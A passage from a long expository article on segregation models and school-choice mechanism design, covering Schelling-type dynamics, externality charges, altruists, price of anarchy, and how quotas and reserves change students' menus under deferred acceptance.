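| Greens in B | 40 | 0.800 | 0.792 | −0.32 |

Together they lose about 1.39, more than fourteen times what the mover gains, because both blocks are now further from an even mix. The next red to leave A gains slightly more than the first, about 0.104, and greens in B have a similar incentive to move to A. If everyone follows these incentives, the blocks separate completely and each resident ends up with a satisfaction of 0.5, compared with 1 in an even mix.

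No resident can fix this alone. A red who moves from the all-red block to the all-green one sees their satisfaction fall from 0.5 to 0.02. Even if equal numbers of reds and greens swap places, 26 of each must move at the same time before the movers are better off. Yet a change from full separation to an even mix would be a Pareto improvement, since all 200 residents would gain by their own rankings. Unlike the total of 1.39, this comparison does not require adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Step 1 is false in this city, and an official who brought about the even mix would be giving people the pattern they prefer.

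### Why the even mix does not last

The even mix is also an equilibrium. A red who leaves a block of 50 reds and 50 greens for an identical block sees their utility fall from 1 to 0.995, so nobody gains by moving. But people also move because of a new job or a sick parent, and one equilibrium survives such moves much better than the other.

Grauwin and colleagues treat these other reasons as noise. At each step they pick a resident and an empty home at random, and the resident moves there with probability

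1 / (1 + exp(−Δ*u*/*T*)),

where Δ*u* is the resident's gain in satisfaction and *T* sets the amount of noise. With *T* = 0.1, a red in an evenly mixed block accepts the slightly worse home about 49 per cent of the time. A red in the all-red block accepts a home in the all-green block less than 1 per cent of the time. How much noise to assume matters a good deal in this field, and is part of the dispute between Bruch and Mare and their critics.

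Small departures from the even mix then lead to more departures. Suppose two reds happen to leave one 50–50 block for the other. A third red now gains about 0.006 by following them, and a fourth gains about 0.012, while a red who went back would lose slightly. Each departure makes the next more attractive, so the block can lose all its reds.

The economist Junfu Zhang had found the same in a 2004 model in which residents trade places. "Segregation is stable not because people like it," Zhang wrote, but because anyone who wants to change it must cross the colour line alone and end up worse off. Economists call this a coordination failure. Pancs and Vriend attributed the problem to externalities.

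The working paper adds a way to predict where the city will end up. A potential function is a single number *F* for the whole city that changes, with every move, by exactly the mover's own gain or loss:

*F*(after) − *F*(before) = Δ*u*.

When such a function exists, the long-run probability of any pattern is proportional to exp(*F*/*T*). With little noise, the city therefore spends nearly all its time in the patterns with the highest *F*.

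If residents move into an empty city one at a time, *F* is the sum of their satisfaction levels, each measured on arrival. Total satisfaction, *U*, is the sum once everyone has settled. The two differ because later arrivals change the neighbourhood for earlier ones.

In this example, a large block has almost no empty homes, *m* is again 0.5, and residents' satisfaction depends on the share of homes their own group occupies. As reds fill an all-red block, newcomers' satisfaction on arrival rises from 0 to 1 when the block is half full, then falls to 0.5 when it is full, averaging 0.625. In a mixed block, each group stops at half the homes, so the average on arrival is only 0.5. Separation therefore has the higher potential, even though residents end up half as satisfied as in an even mix.

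For blocks in which each resident has *H* neighbouring homes, Grauwin and colleagues calculate that separation has the higher potential whenever

*m* > 2/(*H* + 3).

With blocks of 100 homes, *H* is 99 and the critical value is about 0.02, so a very slight preference for being in the majority is enough. The exact value depends on the model's details. Shifting the peak by half a neighbour makes it negative, and simulations on a grid with eight neighbours put it near 0.35. In all the paper's versions of the model, though, it approaches zero as neighbourhoods grow.

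They also apply the method to Schelling's own rule, with a threshold of one-half. For two groups of equal size, the potential rises in step with the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation that Duncan and Duncan introduced in 1955. Each time a discontented resident moves to a block where they are content, the city becomes more segregated by that index.

### Charging for the effect on others

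The red who moved from A to B ignored a loss of 1.39 to other people. An official could make movers take part of that loss into account by charging them for harm and paying them for benefits. The mover then weighs

Δ*u* + *α*(Δ*U* − Δ*u*),

where Δ*U* is the change in everyone's satisfaction, including the mover's, so that the bracket is the effect on others. The rate *α* runs from 0, where people consider only themselves, to 1, where they pay for all the harm they do. Economists call a charge at the full rate a Pigouvian tax.

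In the worked example, the red would gain 0.096 by moving and face a charge of 1.39*α*, so a rate of about 7 per cent is enough to stop the move. Undoing separation takes a much higher rate. The first red to enter the all-green block loses 0.48 and gives the 100 greens there a combined gain of 0.99, so the reward would have to be about 49 per cent of that gain before the red would move in.

*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) solves a simpler model exactly. It has one group of residents, whose satisfaction depends on how full their block is, following the same peaked curve with its top at half full. The example city has 36 blocks of 100 homes, with half the homes occupied. If residents spread out evenly, everyone has a satisfaction of 1. With *m* = 0.5 and no charge, they crowd into 20 blocks that are about 90 per cent full and leave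 the other 16 empty, and their satisfaction is about 0.6.

As the rate rises, the city switches to the even state at

*α* = 1/(3 − 2*m*).

This is one-half when *m* = 0.5 and one-third when *m* = 0. Standard theory suggests that only the full rate is enough, and the authors call their result surprising and say it needs more analysis. But a low rate does not always help. At *m* = 0.8, overall satisfaction stays the same until the rate passes 20 per cent, and the best state requires about 71 per cent.

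The working paper's two-group simulations use a city of 400 homes, with 180 reds and 180 greens, eight neighbouring homes around each home, and *T* = 0.1. When *m* = 0.5 and nobody pays a charge, a random starting pattern turns into two large single-colour areas. The segregation index, which is 0 for a random scatter and 1 for complete separation, settles near 0.8, and average satisfaction settles near 0.6. For *m* between about 0.2 and 0.8, residents who move freely end up less satisfied than they would be in a random scatter. A charge of one-fifth of the effect on others is enough to reduce separation and raise satisfaction for *m* between 0.4 and 0.7.

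The rates of 7, 20 and 50 per cent come from different set-ups, and none is an estimate for a real city. An official setting any such charge would have to know how each move affects the satisfaction of everyone nearby. The working paper acknowledges that authorities rarely have such detailed local information, which is a version of Hayek's objection.

*Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model* (Okada, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) finds that a simulated city can reach the high-satisfaction state at a lower average charge if the rate varies with how full each block is. The city had one group and 25 blocks of 100 homes each. Residents of half-full blocks, who are the most satisfied, faced the highest rate, and residents of nearly empty or overcrowded blocks faced almost none. The average was lower than under a uniform charge because the varying rate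 targeted the people who needed an incentive to move. Someone who leaves a comfortable block for a sparse one helps the sparse block's residents, but will not go without an incentive. People in sparse blocks already want to move somewhere fuller, and their moves tend to raise total satisfaction anyway.

A charge constrains people only in the milder sense that it raises a price. How much it burdens them would depend on their income, which these models leave out.

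### Votes by neighbours

Residents could also do the coordinating themselves. In other simulations, Grauwin and colleagues let the residents of the four homes nearest an empty one vote on whether a newcomer may have it. Each voter considers only their own satisfaction, with some randomness. A majority admits the newcomer, and a tie gives them an even chance.

In a city that started out highly divided, with *m* = 0.5, this rule broke up the two single-colour areas and produced a local mix. Without a vote, a red who moves into a green area usually leaves before another red arrives. With a vote, the first red and the greens around it all want a more even mix, so they vote to admit a second red. Once an area is mixed, its residents tend to vote against newcomers who would unbalance it.

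The rule can work even when only some of the people affected by a move vote. When each resident had 44 neighbours, a move could affect up to 88 people, and the rule still broke up the divided areas with only four of them voting. When voters almost always voted in their own interest, however, the city settled into stripes. The average resident then had more neighbours of the other colour than of their own for most values of *m*, and residents were less satisfied than when votes were slightly noisier. The voters had looked after their immediate surroundings at the expense of people a little further away.

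This scheme answers the objection about knowledge, because no central authority has to know anything. But it restricts movers more than a charge does, because a newcomer whom the neighbours reject cannot have the home at any price. The vote produces a mix only because these voters want one, and voters who preferred their own group could use the same rule to keep others out, much as white owners did with racial covenants.

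### A few altruists

Changing a few people's motives can be enough, without any rule. Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018) returned to the one-group model in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, with 40 per cent of homes occupied and *m* = 0. Most residents are egoists, who move only if they gain, and the rest are altruists, who move only if total satisfaction rises.

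A city of egoists crowds into blocks that are about 71 per cent full, and average satisfaction is about 0.586. As the altruists' share *p* of the population grows, satisfaction at first stays the same. It then climbs steeply and reaches 1 at

*p* = 1/(2*ρ*₀*Q*),

where *Q* is the number of blocks and *ρ*₀ is the share of homes that are occupied. With 36 blocks, this is about 3.5 per cent of residents. It works out at just enough altruists to fill half of one block, however large the city is.

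The process goes in rounds:

1. Altruists leave the crowded blocks, because their departure helps the many people who stay.
2. They gather in one sparse block, which becomes more attractive as it fills.
3. Egoists from the crowded blocks start to move in for their own benefit.
4. When the block is half full, the altruists leave and begin again in another sparse block.

Each round leaves the crowded blocks a little less crowded, until no one has a reason to move. The altruists make a better option available to the egoists, who could not have created it alone, without giving them new information or blocking any of their choices. The residents of Beverly who signed pledges also accepted personal disadvantages for the sake of the whole neighbourhood.

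Jensen and colleagues say that the model cannot be applied directly to real systems, because people anticipate one another and disagree about what the social optimum is. The altruists in the model know exactly which moves raise total satisfaction and keep making them indefinitely. A classroom version of these models can at least include anticipation.

### Small investments

A city that cannot change people's motives might change its neighbourhoods instead. Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026), in *Cities at Play*, asked how much a city must spend on neighbourhoods to rule out bad equilibria. In their model, satisfaction with a neighbourhood typically rises with its population at first, then falls as it becomes crowded, though this pattern may differ between neighbourhoods.

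Careless spending on neighbourhoods can leave everyone much worse off. Suppose two identical neighbourhoods each hold half the population, and everyone has a satisfaction of 1. The city then raises the satisfaction that one of them offers by about 0.02 at every population level. A few people move there, which leaves the other emptier and less attractive, so more people follow. Everyone ends up in the improved neighbourhood, which is now so overcrowded that their satisfaction falls to 0.02. The paper compares this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. An equally small improvement to the abandoned neighbourhood brings people back and raises total satisfaction to 1.02.

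Their main theorem concerns the best total satisfaction that the city could achieve, which they call opt. For a target fraction *ε* of that total, investments that cost at most

0.81*ε*² × opt

ensure that every equilibrium reaches at least *ε* × opt. To guarantee a tenth of the best total, the city has to spend at most 0.81 per cent of it. To guarantee half, it may have to spend about 20 per cent. They also give a case that requires at least 0.12*ε*² × opt, so the square in the formula cannot be improved.

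The method is to guarantee a minimum standard in chosen neighbourhoods, so that they remain tolerable when they are almost empty or completely full. Nobody elsewhere will then accept anything below that standard while one of those neighbourhoods has room. The city can spend little because it pays only for improvements at these extremes, and people bring about the remaining change by choosing to move. In a second example, an inner city is 16 per cent full and ten suburbs are 84 per cent full. A small investment in the centre brings every area to 50 per cent and leaves every resident better off.

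Of all the interventions in these models, this one comes closest to refuting step 3, because it adds options and removes none. However, the theorem is about satisfaction, not the mix of groups. Gairing and colleagues say their model is equivalent to Schelling's two-group version if the empty homes are treated as a second group. Empty homes have no preferences, so this translation leaves out the second group's satisfaction. The cost formula also assumes that raising satisfaction by a given amount costs roughly the same in a crowded area as in an empty one.

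### Games among people who seek variety

Computer scientists have studied how bad an equilibrium can be when they know only roughly what people want. In their version of Schelling's model, players of several types occupy the points of a network. A player may jump to an empty point, or two players may swap if both gain. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that free choice loses none of the best total, and a value of 2 means that it can lose half. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

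*Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (2019) applied these measures to integration among players who want neighbours of their own type. It measured integration by counting the players with at least one neighbour of another type. With *n* players, the most integrated arrangement can have *n*/2 times as many such players as even the most integrated equilibrium, according to a summary in *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2022). If the players live along a line, the ratio is only a small constant.

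Bilò and colleagues then gave the players single-peaked preferences, so that a player is most satisfied at some share of neighbours of their own type and has zero satisfaction when all of them are. They justified this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. In 1982, 54 per cent of its black respondents said they would choose a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, and 14 per cent said they would choose an all-black one.

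If every player has nearly the same number of neighbours and the peak is at one-half or lower, an equilibrium always exists and any series of profitable swaps leads to one. If the peak is above one-half, there may be no equilibrium. With two groups of equal size, a peak at one-half and the same number of neighbours for everyone, the best equilibrium is as integrated as any arrangement could be. In the worst equilibrium, more than half as many players have some contact with the other type as in the most integrated arrangement. The loss can be greater when one group is much smaller than the other. If everyone has eight neighbours, fewer than a quarter as many players may then have such contact in the worst equilibrium.

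These results are compatible with Zhang's. An integrated equilibrium can exist even if noisy moves lead to a different one. Also, Zhang's residents, unlike these players, would rather live entirely among their own group than entirely among the other group.

Narayanan, Sabbagh and Voudouris (2023), in *Diversity-Seeking Jump Games in Networks*, went further and studied players who want as large a share of other types around them as possible. With *k* types of equal size, the price of anarchy is at most

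*k*/(*k* − 1),

which is 2 for two types and 1.25 for five. With many types, almost any stable arrangement is close to the best. If the types differ in size, the bound rises to *n*/(*k* − 1), so a small minority can make a bad equilibrium much worse. Even the best equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by about 5 per cent.

These players are perfectly happy as the only one of their type, surrounded by neighbours who are all alike, and it is debatable whether that counts as diversity. Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues (2025), in *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs*, therefore let players count how many other types they have as neighbours. The price of anarchy is then exactly

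*n*(*k* − 1) / (*n* − *n*max + 1),

where *n*max is the size of the largest type. For 100 players in four equal types it is about 3.9, and it grows with the number of types instead of shrinking.

The proof shows where the loss comes from. In any equilibrium, some empty point lies next to a player, say a red one. Every player who is not red must already have at least one neighbour of another type, or they would jump to that point. They may have neighbours of only one other type, whereas in the best arrangement each player might have neighbours of all *k* − 1 other types, so the possible loss grows with the number of types. A wish for variety therefore protects people from complete isolation but not from a stable pattern with much less variety than they could have had. With three or more types, players may also keep moving in a cycle without ever settling.

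In one class of games, selfish moves can steadily increase the mix. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) analyzes games in which each player chooses a location and cares only about the ratio of other types to their own type there. These games have a potential function that is approximately the entropy of the mix at each location, weighted by the number of players. Entropy measures how evenly the types are mixed and is highest when all are equally common. Every move that benefits the mover raises this potential if players seek other types and lowers it if they seek their own. In both cases, the number of moves needed to reach an equilibrium grows no faster than roughly the cube of the number of players.

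In the two blocks of the worked example, a red with this taste for other types would move in the opposite direction, from B to A. B has 40 greens and 60 reds, while A would have 60 greens and 41 reds, counting the mover. These blocks can therefore become more mixed without official intervention.

### When people prefer their own group

Separation is better by the same arithmetic if people simply want more of their own group around them. With *u*(*s*) = *s* in place of the peaked curve, full separation gives everyone a satisfaction of 1, and an even mix gives everyone 0.5. The red who moves from A to B gains about 0.20, and this time the other residents also gain about 0.21 between them. An official who correctly priced the move's effects on others would have to pay the red to leave.

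Grauwin and colleagues identify a whole class of preferences for which free choice and total satisfaction point the same way. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green neighbours, and suppose that

red's utility = *aR* + *bG*

green's utility = *bR* + *dG*.

The potential is then exactly half of total satisfaction, so the patterns that selfish moves tend to lead to also have the highest total. A charge on externalities would not change which patterns those are. Groups mix if 2*b* > *a* + *d*, that is, if people value a neighbour from the other group more than one from their own, averaged over the two groups. Otherwise they separate. For people with these preferences, step 1 is close to true, although some residents may still lose even when the total is high.

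The formula requires each group to value the other equally. If reds want to live near greens but greens want to avoid reds, no potential function of this kind exists. The two groups are then like the conformist and the nonconformist with their painted walls, and correcting externalities cannot give both what they want.

With the peaked curve, the loss from separation depends on *m*. When *m* is close to 1, people still prefer an even mix but lose very little by separation, so a charge can recover little. The loss is large when *m* is in the middle of its range, where people like a mix much better than separation but dislike being in a small minority even more than separation. Grauwin and colleagues conclude that coordination can break up separation only if residents have some preference for mixed neighbourhoods.

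An observer cannot tell from a map which case applies. Residents with the peaked curve at *m* = 0.5 and residents with *u*(*s*) = *s* both end up in one all-red block and one all-green block. An even mix would double satisfaction for residents with the peaked curve and halve it for those with *u*(*s*) = *s*.

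## Mechanism design: how far a pattern can be reached while choices stay free

Officials can ask people what they want when a map cannot show it. School systems do this every year when they collect ranked lists from families and use a fixed rule to assign places. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, can make the override argument precise. We can write a rule that aims at a mix, leave everyone's list unchanged, and work out who loses which options. To do this, we first need a measure of how much choice a person has.

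### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three assumptions:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

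Suppose one family can choose only school A and another only school B. By the first assumption, they are equally free. If school C is added to both sets, the third assumption implies that {A, C} and {B, C} offer equal freedom. In the same way, {B, C} equals {B, D}, so {A, C} equals {B, D}, and any two pairs of schools are equal. By the second assumption, {A, B} offers more freedom than {A}, so by the third, {A, B, C} offers more than {A, C}. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that only the number of options matters.

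Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive". It implies that someone who can already travel in a blue car gains as much freedom from the offer of a red car as from the offer of a train. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) adds that one way of walking to work and one way of cycling arguably offer more freedom than ten ways of walking. The value of the options matters too. A family with places at six failing schools has more options than a family with places at two good ones, but few parents would prefer the six.

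These objections apply when each set contains something the other lacks. If one set contains everything in the other and more, there is no need to count, and it is hard to argue that the larger set offers less freedom.

### Menus

For a family applying to schools, the set to measure is its menu, the schools it could get by changing its own list while everyone else's stay fixed. In symbols, if *R*ᵢ is person *i*'s report, *R*₋ᵢ is everyone else's and *φ*ᵢ is the place that the mechanism gives *i*, the menu is

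*M*ᵢ(*R*₋ᵢ) = {*φ*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ, *R*₋ᵢ) : *R*ᵢ is any list *i* could submit}.

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, use menus to measure freedom. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's menu is {Yes, No} if the others are evenly split. Otherwise, it contains only the result the others have settled. A voter who agrees with a large majority is satisfied but has no freedom in this sense.

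Menus are easiest to interpret when the mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it gives each person their favourite item on their own menu. Filling in the form honestly then gives the same result as seeing the menu and picking from it. Nobody overrules the family's judgement, but other people's lists and the city's rule determine its options.

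Basteck and Lojkine say that one mechanism gives a person more freedom than another if, whatever other people report, the person's menu under the first contains their menu under the second, and is sometimes larger. One mechanism Pareto-dominates another if nobody is ever worse off under it and somebody is sometimes better off. Their main theorem is that one strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates another exactly when it gives everyone at least as much freedom and gives somebody more.

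A family that picks its favourite from a larger menu cannot do worse, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose the first mechanism never leaves a family worse off, but in some case its menu lacks a school that is on the family's menu under the second. If that school were the family's clear favourite, the family would get it under the second mechanism but not under the first, which contradicts the assumption.

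This step needs a condition called top-richness, which requires each result that matters to a person to be their clear favourite under at least one ranking they might have. Without it the theorem can fail. Suppose a person's favourite is always *a* or *b*, and never *c*. A mechanism that grants this favourite has the menu {*a*, *b*}, and one that always imposes *c* has the menu {*c*}. The first is better for this person, yet its menu does not include *c*.

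Top-richness is a mild condition for school places. The greater limitation is that the theorem does not address how freedom is shared among people. A dictatorship also maximises freedom by this definition, because nobody else's menu can grow without shrinking the dictator's. To compare people's freedom, Basteck and Lojkine return to counting the options on each menu. If every strict ranking is equally likely and people's rankings are independent, the average number of options on a person's menu is the total number of possible results multiplied by that person's chance of getting their first choice. With ten schools and a 30 per cent chance of the first choice, the average menu has three schools.

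### Deferred acceptance

Most places that assign pupils centrally use student-proposing deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each school has a priority order, which may depend on siblings, distance, test scores or a lottery. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Every student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
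2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the newcomers with the students it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who may include students it held before.
3. The second step repeats until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

Because no place is final until the end, a student loses nothing by trying for a popular school first. Boston used to make places final in each round. A family that missed its first choice could find its second already full, so one parents' group suggested that members rank an undersubscribed school they liked first. A list written on that advice misstates the family's preferences, and an official who planned a mix around such lists would be working from bad information.

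Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, and its result is stable. In school choice, stable means that no student gets a place they would rather refuse, no seat stays empty while a student prefers it to their own place, and no student has justified envy. A student has justified envy if a school they prefer to their own admitted someone with lower priority there. Every student likes the deferred acceptance result at least as well as any other stable result.

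However, some pupils might still want to trade. Suppose pupils 1, 2 and 3 apply to schools *a*, *b* and *c*, which have one seat each. Pupil 1 likes *b* best, then *a*. Pupils 2 and 3 like *a* best, then *b*. School *a* gives priority to 1, then 3, then 2, and school *b* gives priority to 2, then 1, then 3. In the first round, 3 displaces 2 at *a*. Pupil 2 then displaces 1 at *b*, and 1 displaces 3 at *a*. Pupil 1 ends up at *a*, 2 at *b* and 3 at *c*. Pupils 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping, but then 3 could object that *a* had admitted 2, who has lower priority there.

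Another procedure, top trading cycles, allows the swap. Each student points to their favourite school that still has seats, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. At least one closed loop always forms. The students in the loop are assigned to the schools they point to and removed, and the process repeats with the remaining students and seats. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof and leaves no mutually beneficial trades, but it can create justified envy.

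Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved in 2009 that, if every school is willing to take every student, no strategy-proof rule can give some students a school they prefer to their place under deferred acceptance without making any other student worse off. Suppose some rule did, and it moved one student to a school she prefers. If she had listed only that school, deferred acceptance would have left her without a place, since otherwise she could have gained under deferred acceptance by lying. A rule that improves on deferred acceptance always places the same students, so the new rule would also leave her without a place. But if that school were really the only one she wanted, she could get it under the new rule by pretending to accept the others on her original list, so the new rule is not strategy-proof.

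### One reserved seat

In a small example, school S has two seats and school T has three. Three majority students (a1, a2 and a3) and one minority student (b1) all prefer S and must rank both schools. S prioritizes students in the order a1, a2, a3, b1.

Without a policy, all four students apply to S, which holds a1 and a2, and a3 and b1 go to T. Now suppose S reserves one seat for a minority student. It first holds b1, the minority applicant with the highest priority, and then fills the other seat from all remaining applicants, choosing a1. Students a2 and a3 go to T.

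None of the four has changed their list or lost the right to apply. But the reserve removes S from a2's menu and adds it to b1's, so a2 can no longer get S by asking for it and b1 now can.

Suppose instead that b1 prefers T. Under a quota that limits S to one majority student, S admits a1 and rejects a2, even though nobody else wants the second seat. Under the reserve, a2 gets that seat because no minority student has applied to S.

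| b1's first choice | Rule at S | a1's menu | a2's menu | a3's menu | b1's menu | Students at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | No policy | S, T | S, T | T | T | a1, a2 |
| S | Quota or reserve | S, T | T | T | S, T | a1, b1 |
| T | No policy | S, T | S, T | T | T | a1, a2 |
| T | Quota | S, T | T | T | S, T | a1 |
| T | Reserve | S, T | S, T | T | S, T | a1, a2 |

When b1 wants S, the reserve moves an option from one person to another, so the four menus still have six items in total. When b1 wants T, the reserve adds S to b1's menu and takes nothing from anyone. The quota takes S from a2 in both cases, because a2 loses the seat under the quota whenever a1 claims it, but under the reserve only if b1 does.

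Neither the quota nor the reserve produces a mix here. The quota leaves S with one majority student and an empty seat, and the reserve leaves it with two majority students. A reserve guarantees that minority students can get in, but the school becomes mixed only if they want to come.

The two policies gave the same result when b1 applied to S. *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (2021) shows more generally that the results are identical if every school with reserved seats has at least as many minority applicants as reserved seats in the first round. An official who was sure of enough minority applicants could use either policy, but otherwise the reserve is safer.

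### When the policy hurts the people it is for

A quota can also harm minority students directly. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proved that in some situations a quota hurts every minority student under any stable mechanism, and that the same can happen under top trading cycles. In one of Kojima's examples, which Che and colleagues retell, school *a* has two seats and school *b* has one. Two majority students want *a*, and a minority student wants *b*. Everyone gets their first choice. School *a* then limits itself to one majority student. The majority student it turns away applies to *b*, has higher priority there, and displaces the minority student, who must take the free seat at *a*. School *a* is now mixed, and both students who moved are worse off.

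Such cases may be fairly common. In *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) simulated school systems and found that rigid quotas left up to 25 per cent of minority students and 55 per cent of majority students worse off in some instances. Officials have to set quotas before they know how many minority students will want each school, and small errors at one school can affect others.

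They proposed reserves as the remedy. To compare the two policies fairly, they matched each quota with the reserve that covers the remaining seats:

reserve = total seats − majority quota.

They proved that deferred acceptance with the reserve then Pareto-dominates deferred acceptance with the quota. Starting from the assignment under the quota, a student who prefers a school with an empty seat can move there, which may free a seat that someone else wants. Each move makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the simulations, up to 30 per cent of minority students and up to 50 per cent of majority students did better under reserves than under quotas.

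Both versions are strategy-proof, so the freedom theorem applies. Every student's menu under the reserve contains their menu under the matching quota, whatever the other students report. A city that replaces a quota with the matching reserve therefore gives some students more freedom without reducing anyone's.

Compared with having no policy, however, a reserve can hurt some minority students without helping the others. Hafalir and colleagues proved only that it cannot make every minority student worse off. In their example, three schools with one seat each give first priority to Mark, a majority student, then to Nell and then to Owen, both minority students. Without a reserve, Mark and Nell get their first choices and Owen gets his second. Mark's school then reserves its seat for a minority student. Owen, who also wanted that school, displaces Mark, and Mark displaces Nell at his second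 choice. Nell then displaces Owen at Mark's original school, which is her second choice. Owen returns to his second choice, and Mark and Nell now have their second choices too.

Reserves rarely seem to make minority students worse off. In the simulations, minority students who gained from reserves outnumbered those who lost by about 50 to one on average. A city can also prevent such losses by reserving at least as many seats at each school as minority students would have filled there without the policy. Hafalir and colleagues recommend estimating those numbers from past years, because families might manipulate a trial run that used their current lists.

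The order in which a school fills its seats can also change how many minority students it admits. Suppose a school has one open seat and one seat reserved for minority students, and it ranks a minority student first, a majority student second and another minority student third. If it fills the reserved seat first, the top minority student takes it and the majority student gets the open seat. If it fills the open seat first, the top minority student takes it and the second minority student gets the reserved seat. Che and colleagues report that Boston's reserve for local children had almost no effect because of the order in which schools filled their seats.

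### Floors, ceilings and assignments that do not exist

Some districts want to guarantee a mix, not just access to it. They set a floor and a ceiling for each group at each school as hard bounds, which the assignment must meet. *School choice with controlled choice constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2014) showed that there may be no acceptable assignment under such bounds.

A ceiling alone would not be enough for such a district. In the working paper behind the article, Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues (2011) imagine a school with 100 seats and a ceiling of 50 white students. If 50 white students attend and nobody else does, the school complies with the ceiling but is completely segregated. A floor for other groups would rule this out, but enough students from those groups would then have to attend to meet it.

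Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the same group, and schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. The district requires X to have a student from their group, but both like X least. Ana prefers Y to Z, and Ben prefers Z to Y. Y gives Ben priority, and Z gives Ana priority. One of them must go to X, which leaves four possibilities.

| Ana | Ben | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Ana prefers Z and has priority there over Ben. |
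| X | Y | Ben prefers Z, which has an empty seat. |
| Y | X | Ben prefers Y and has priority there over Ana. |
| Z | X | Ana prefers Y, which has an empty seat. |

Each assignment either gives someone justified envy or wastes a seat. With students of several groups, there may be no way to meet the bounds without justified envy, even if the district is willing to waste seats. Ehlers and colleagues also proved that under hard bounds no strategy-proof mechanism can always avoid both justified envy within a group and needless waste. A district that insists on hard bounds therefore has to accept some justified envy, some wasted seats or a mechanism under which students can gain by misreporting their preferences.

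The alternative is to treat the limits as soft bounds. A school gives the highest priority to students from groups below their floor, the next highest to groups between floor and ceiling, and the lowest to groups above their ceiling. It can miss its targets if too few students from a group apply. Deferred acceptance with these changing priorities is strategy-proof and always produces an assignment without justified envy or wasted seats. A reserve is a simple case of this approach.

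The paper describes hard bounds as "quite paternalistic", because a district may keep students out of empty seats that they want. The district can also place students wherever they are needed to meet the bounds, whatever they prefer. Soft bounds let parents create a balance without forcing them to. Every student gets the best school on their menu, but the district can't guarantee the mix. This difference is the clearest dividing line that mechanism design offers for the override argument.

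### Overlapping groups and other limits

Reserves are harder to define when a student belongs to more than one group. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Distributional Preferences for Market Design*, consider a school with two seats, one reserved for low-income students and one for minority students. The first applicant in the school's priority order belongs to both groups, the second to neither, the third to the low-income group and the fourth to the minority group.

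If the first applicant can count towards only one reserve, the other seat goes to the minority student or the low-income student, depending on which reserve the school fills first. If the first applicant counts towards both, the other seat goes to the second applicant. But if the first applicant withdraws, the school has to take the third and fourth to fill its reserves, so the second loses a seat because a competitor left. Deferred acceptance can fail when schools choose this way.

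Echenique and colleagues suggest that a school first state which complete groups of students it prefers, without regard to priority. The school then goes down its priority list and admits each applicant who can still be part of a group with the best available mix. They identify three conditions on the school's preferences that make this work. Two of them require, roughly, that a school can turn one best group into another by swapping students one at a time, and that this remains possible when applicants join or leave. If every school meets all three, deferred acceptance using these choices is the only strategy-proof mechanism that fills seats where it can, achieves the best available mix at each school, never gives students a place they find unacceptable, and allows justified envy only where the mix requires it.

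Other limits cause problems even when there is no target for the mix of groups. In *Priority Blockers*, Ehlers and Yenmez (2026) describe a refugee resettlement site with room for three adults and three children. After it accepts a couple, the next family in line, with two adults and three children, no longer fits, but a parent and child behind them would. The site must either accept the parent and child ahead of the larger family or leave usable space empty.

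Stable assignments can fail to exist here too. Ehlers and Yenmez cite a 2024 result by Kamada and Kojima that if one school has any upper limit other than a simple number of seats, some combination of preferences and priorities leaves no stable assignment. The result uses a strict definition of stability, which counts a student's envy even if the limit makes it impossible to satisfy.

Ehlers and Yenmez examine a "greedy" rule, which skips anyone who does not fit and admits the next person who does. It leaves nobody worse off than any assignment that fully respects priorities. If every school's choices meet two conditions, the rule is also strategy-proof, and no other strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates it. The first condition is that extra applicants never lead a school to admit someone it would otherwise have rejected. The second is that they never reduce the number it admits. Separate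 ceilings for non-overlapping groups satisfy both conditions, but ceilings for overlapping groups may not.

If either condition fails at one school, adding a single school with one seat is enough to create a case where people can gain by misreporting under the greedy rule. No strategy-proof mechanism can then match the greedy rule for every student in every case. In a simulation based on American refugee data, the greedy rule gave 19 to 33 per cent of families a place they preferred to the one they got under an earlier mechanism, and no family did worse, but families could sometimes gain by misreporting. The families' preferences were also simulated, so these figures show what is possible and do not estimate real benefits.

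### Why some menu must shrink

The freedom theorem supports part of the override argument. Suppose a city already uses a strategy-proof mechanism that no other strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates. By the theorem, no strategy-proof alternative can give somebody more freedom without giving somebody else less. An alternative that left every menu unchanged would also leave every student's place unchanged, because each student would still get their favourite option. So any strategy-proof rule that changes the pattern must remove an option from somebody's menu in at least one case.

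Deferred acceptance without a reserve is such a starting point, given the 2009 result, so the reserved seat at S could not always help b1 without sometimes leaving a2 worse off. Better design can reduce the number of cases in which someone loses, as the reserve does compared with the quota, but cannot eliminate them.

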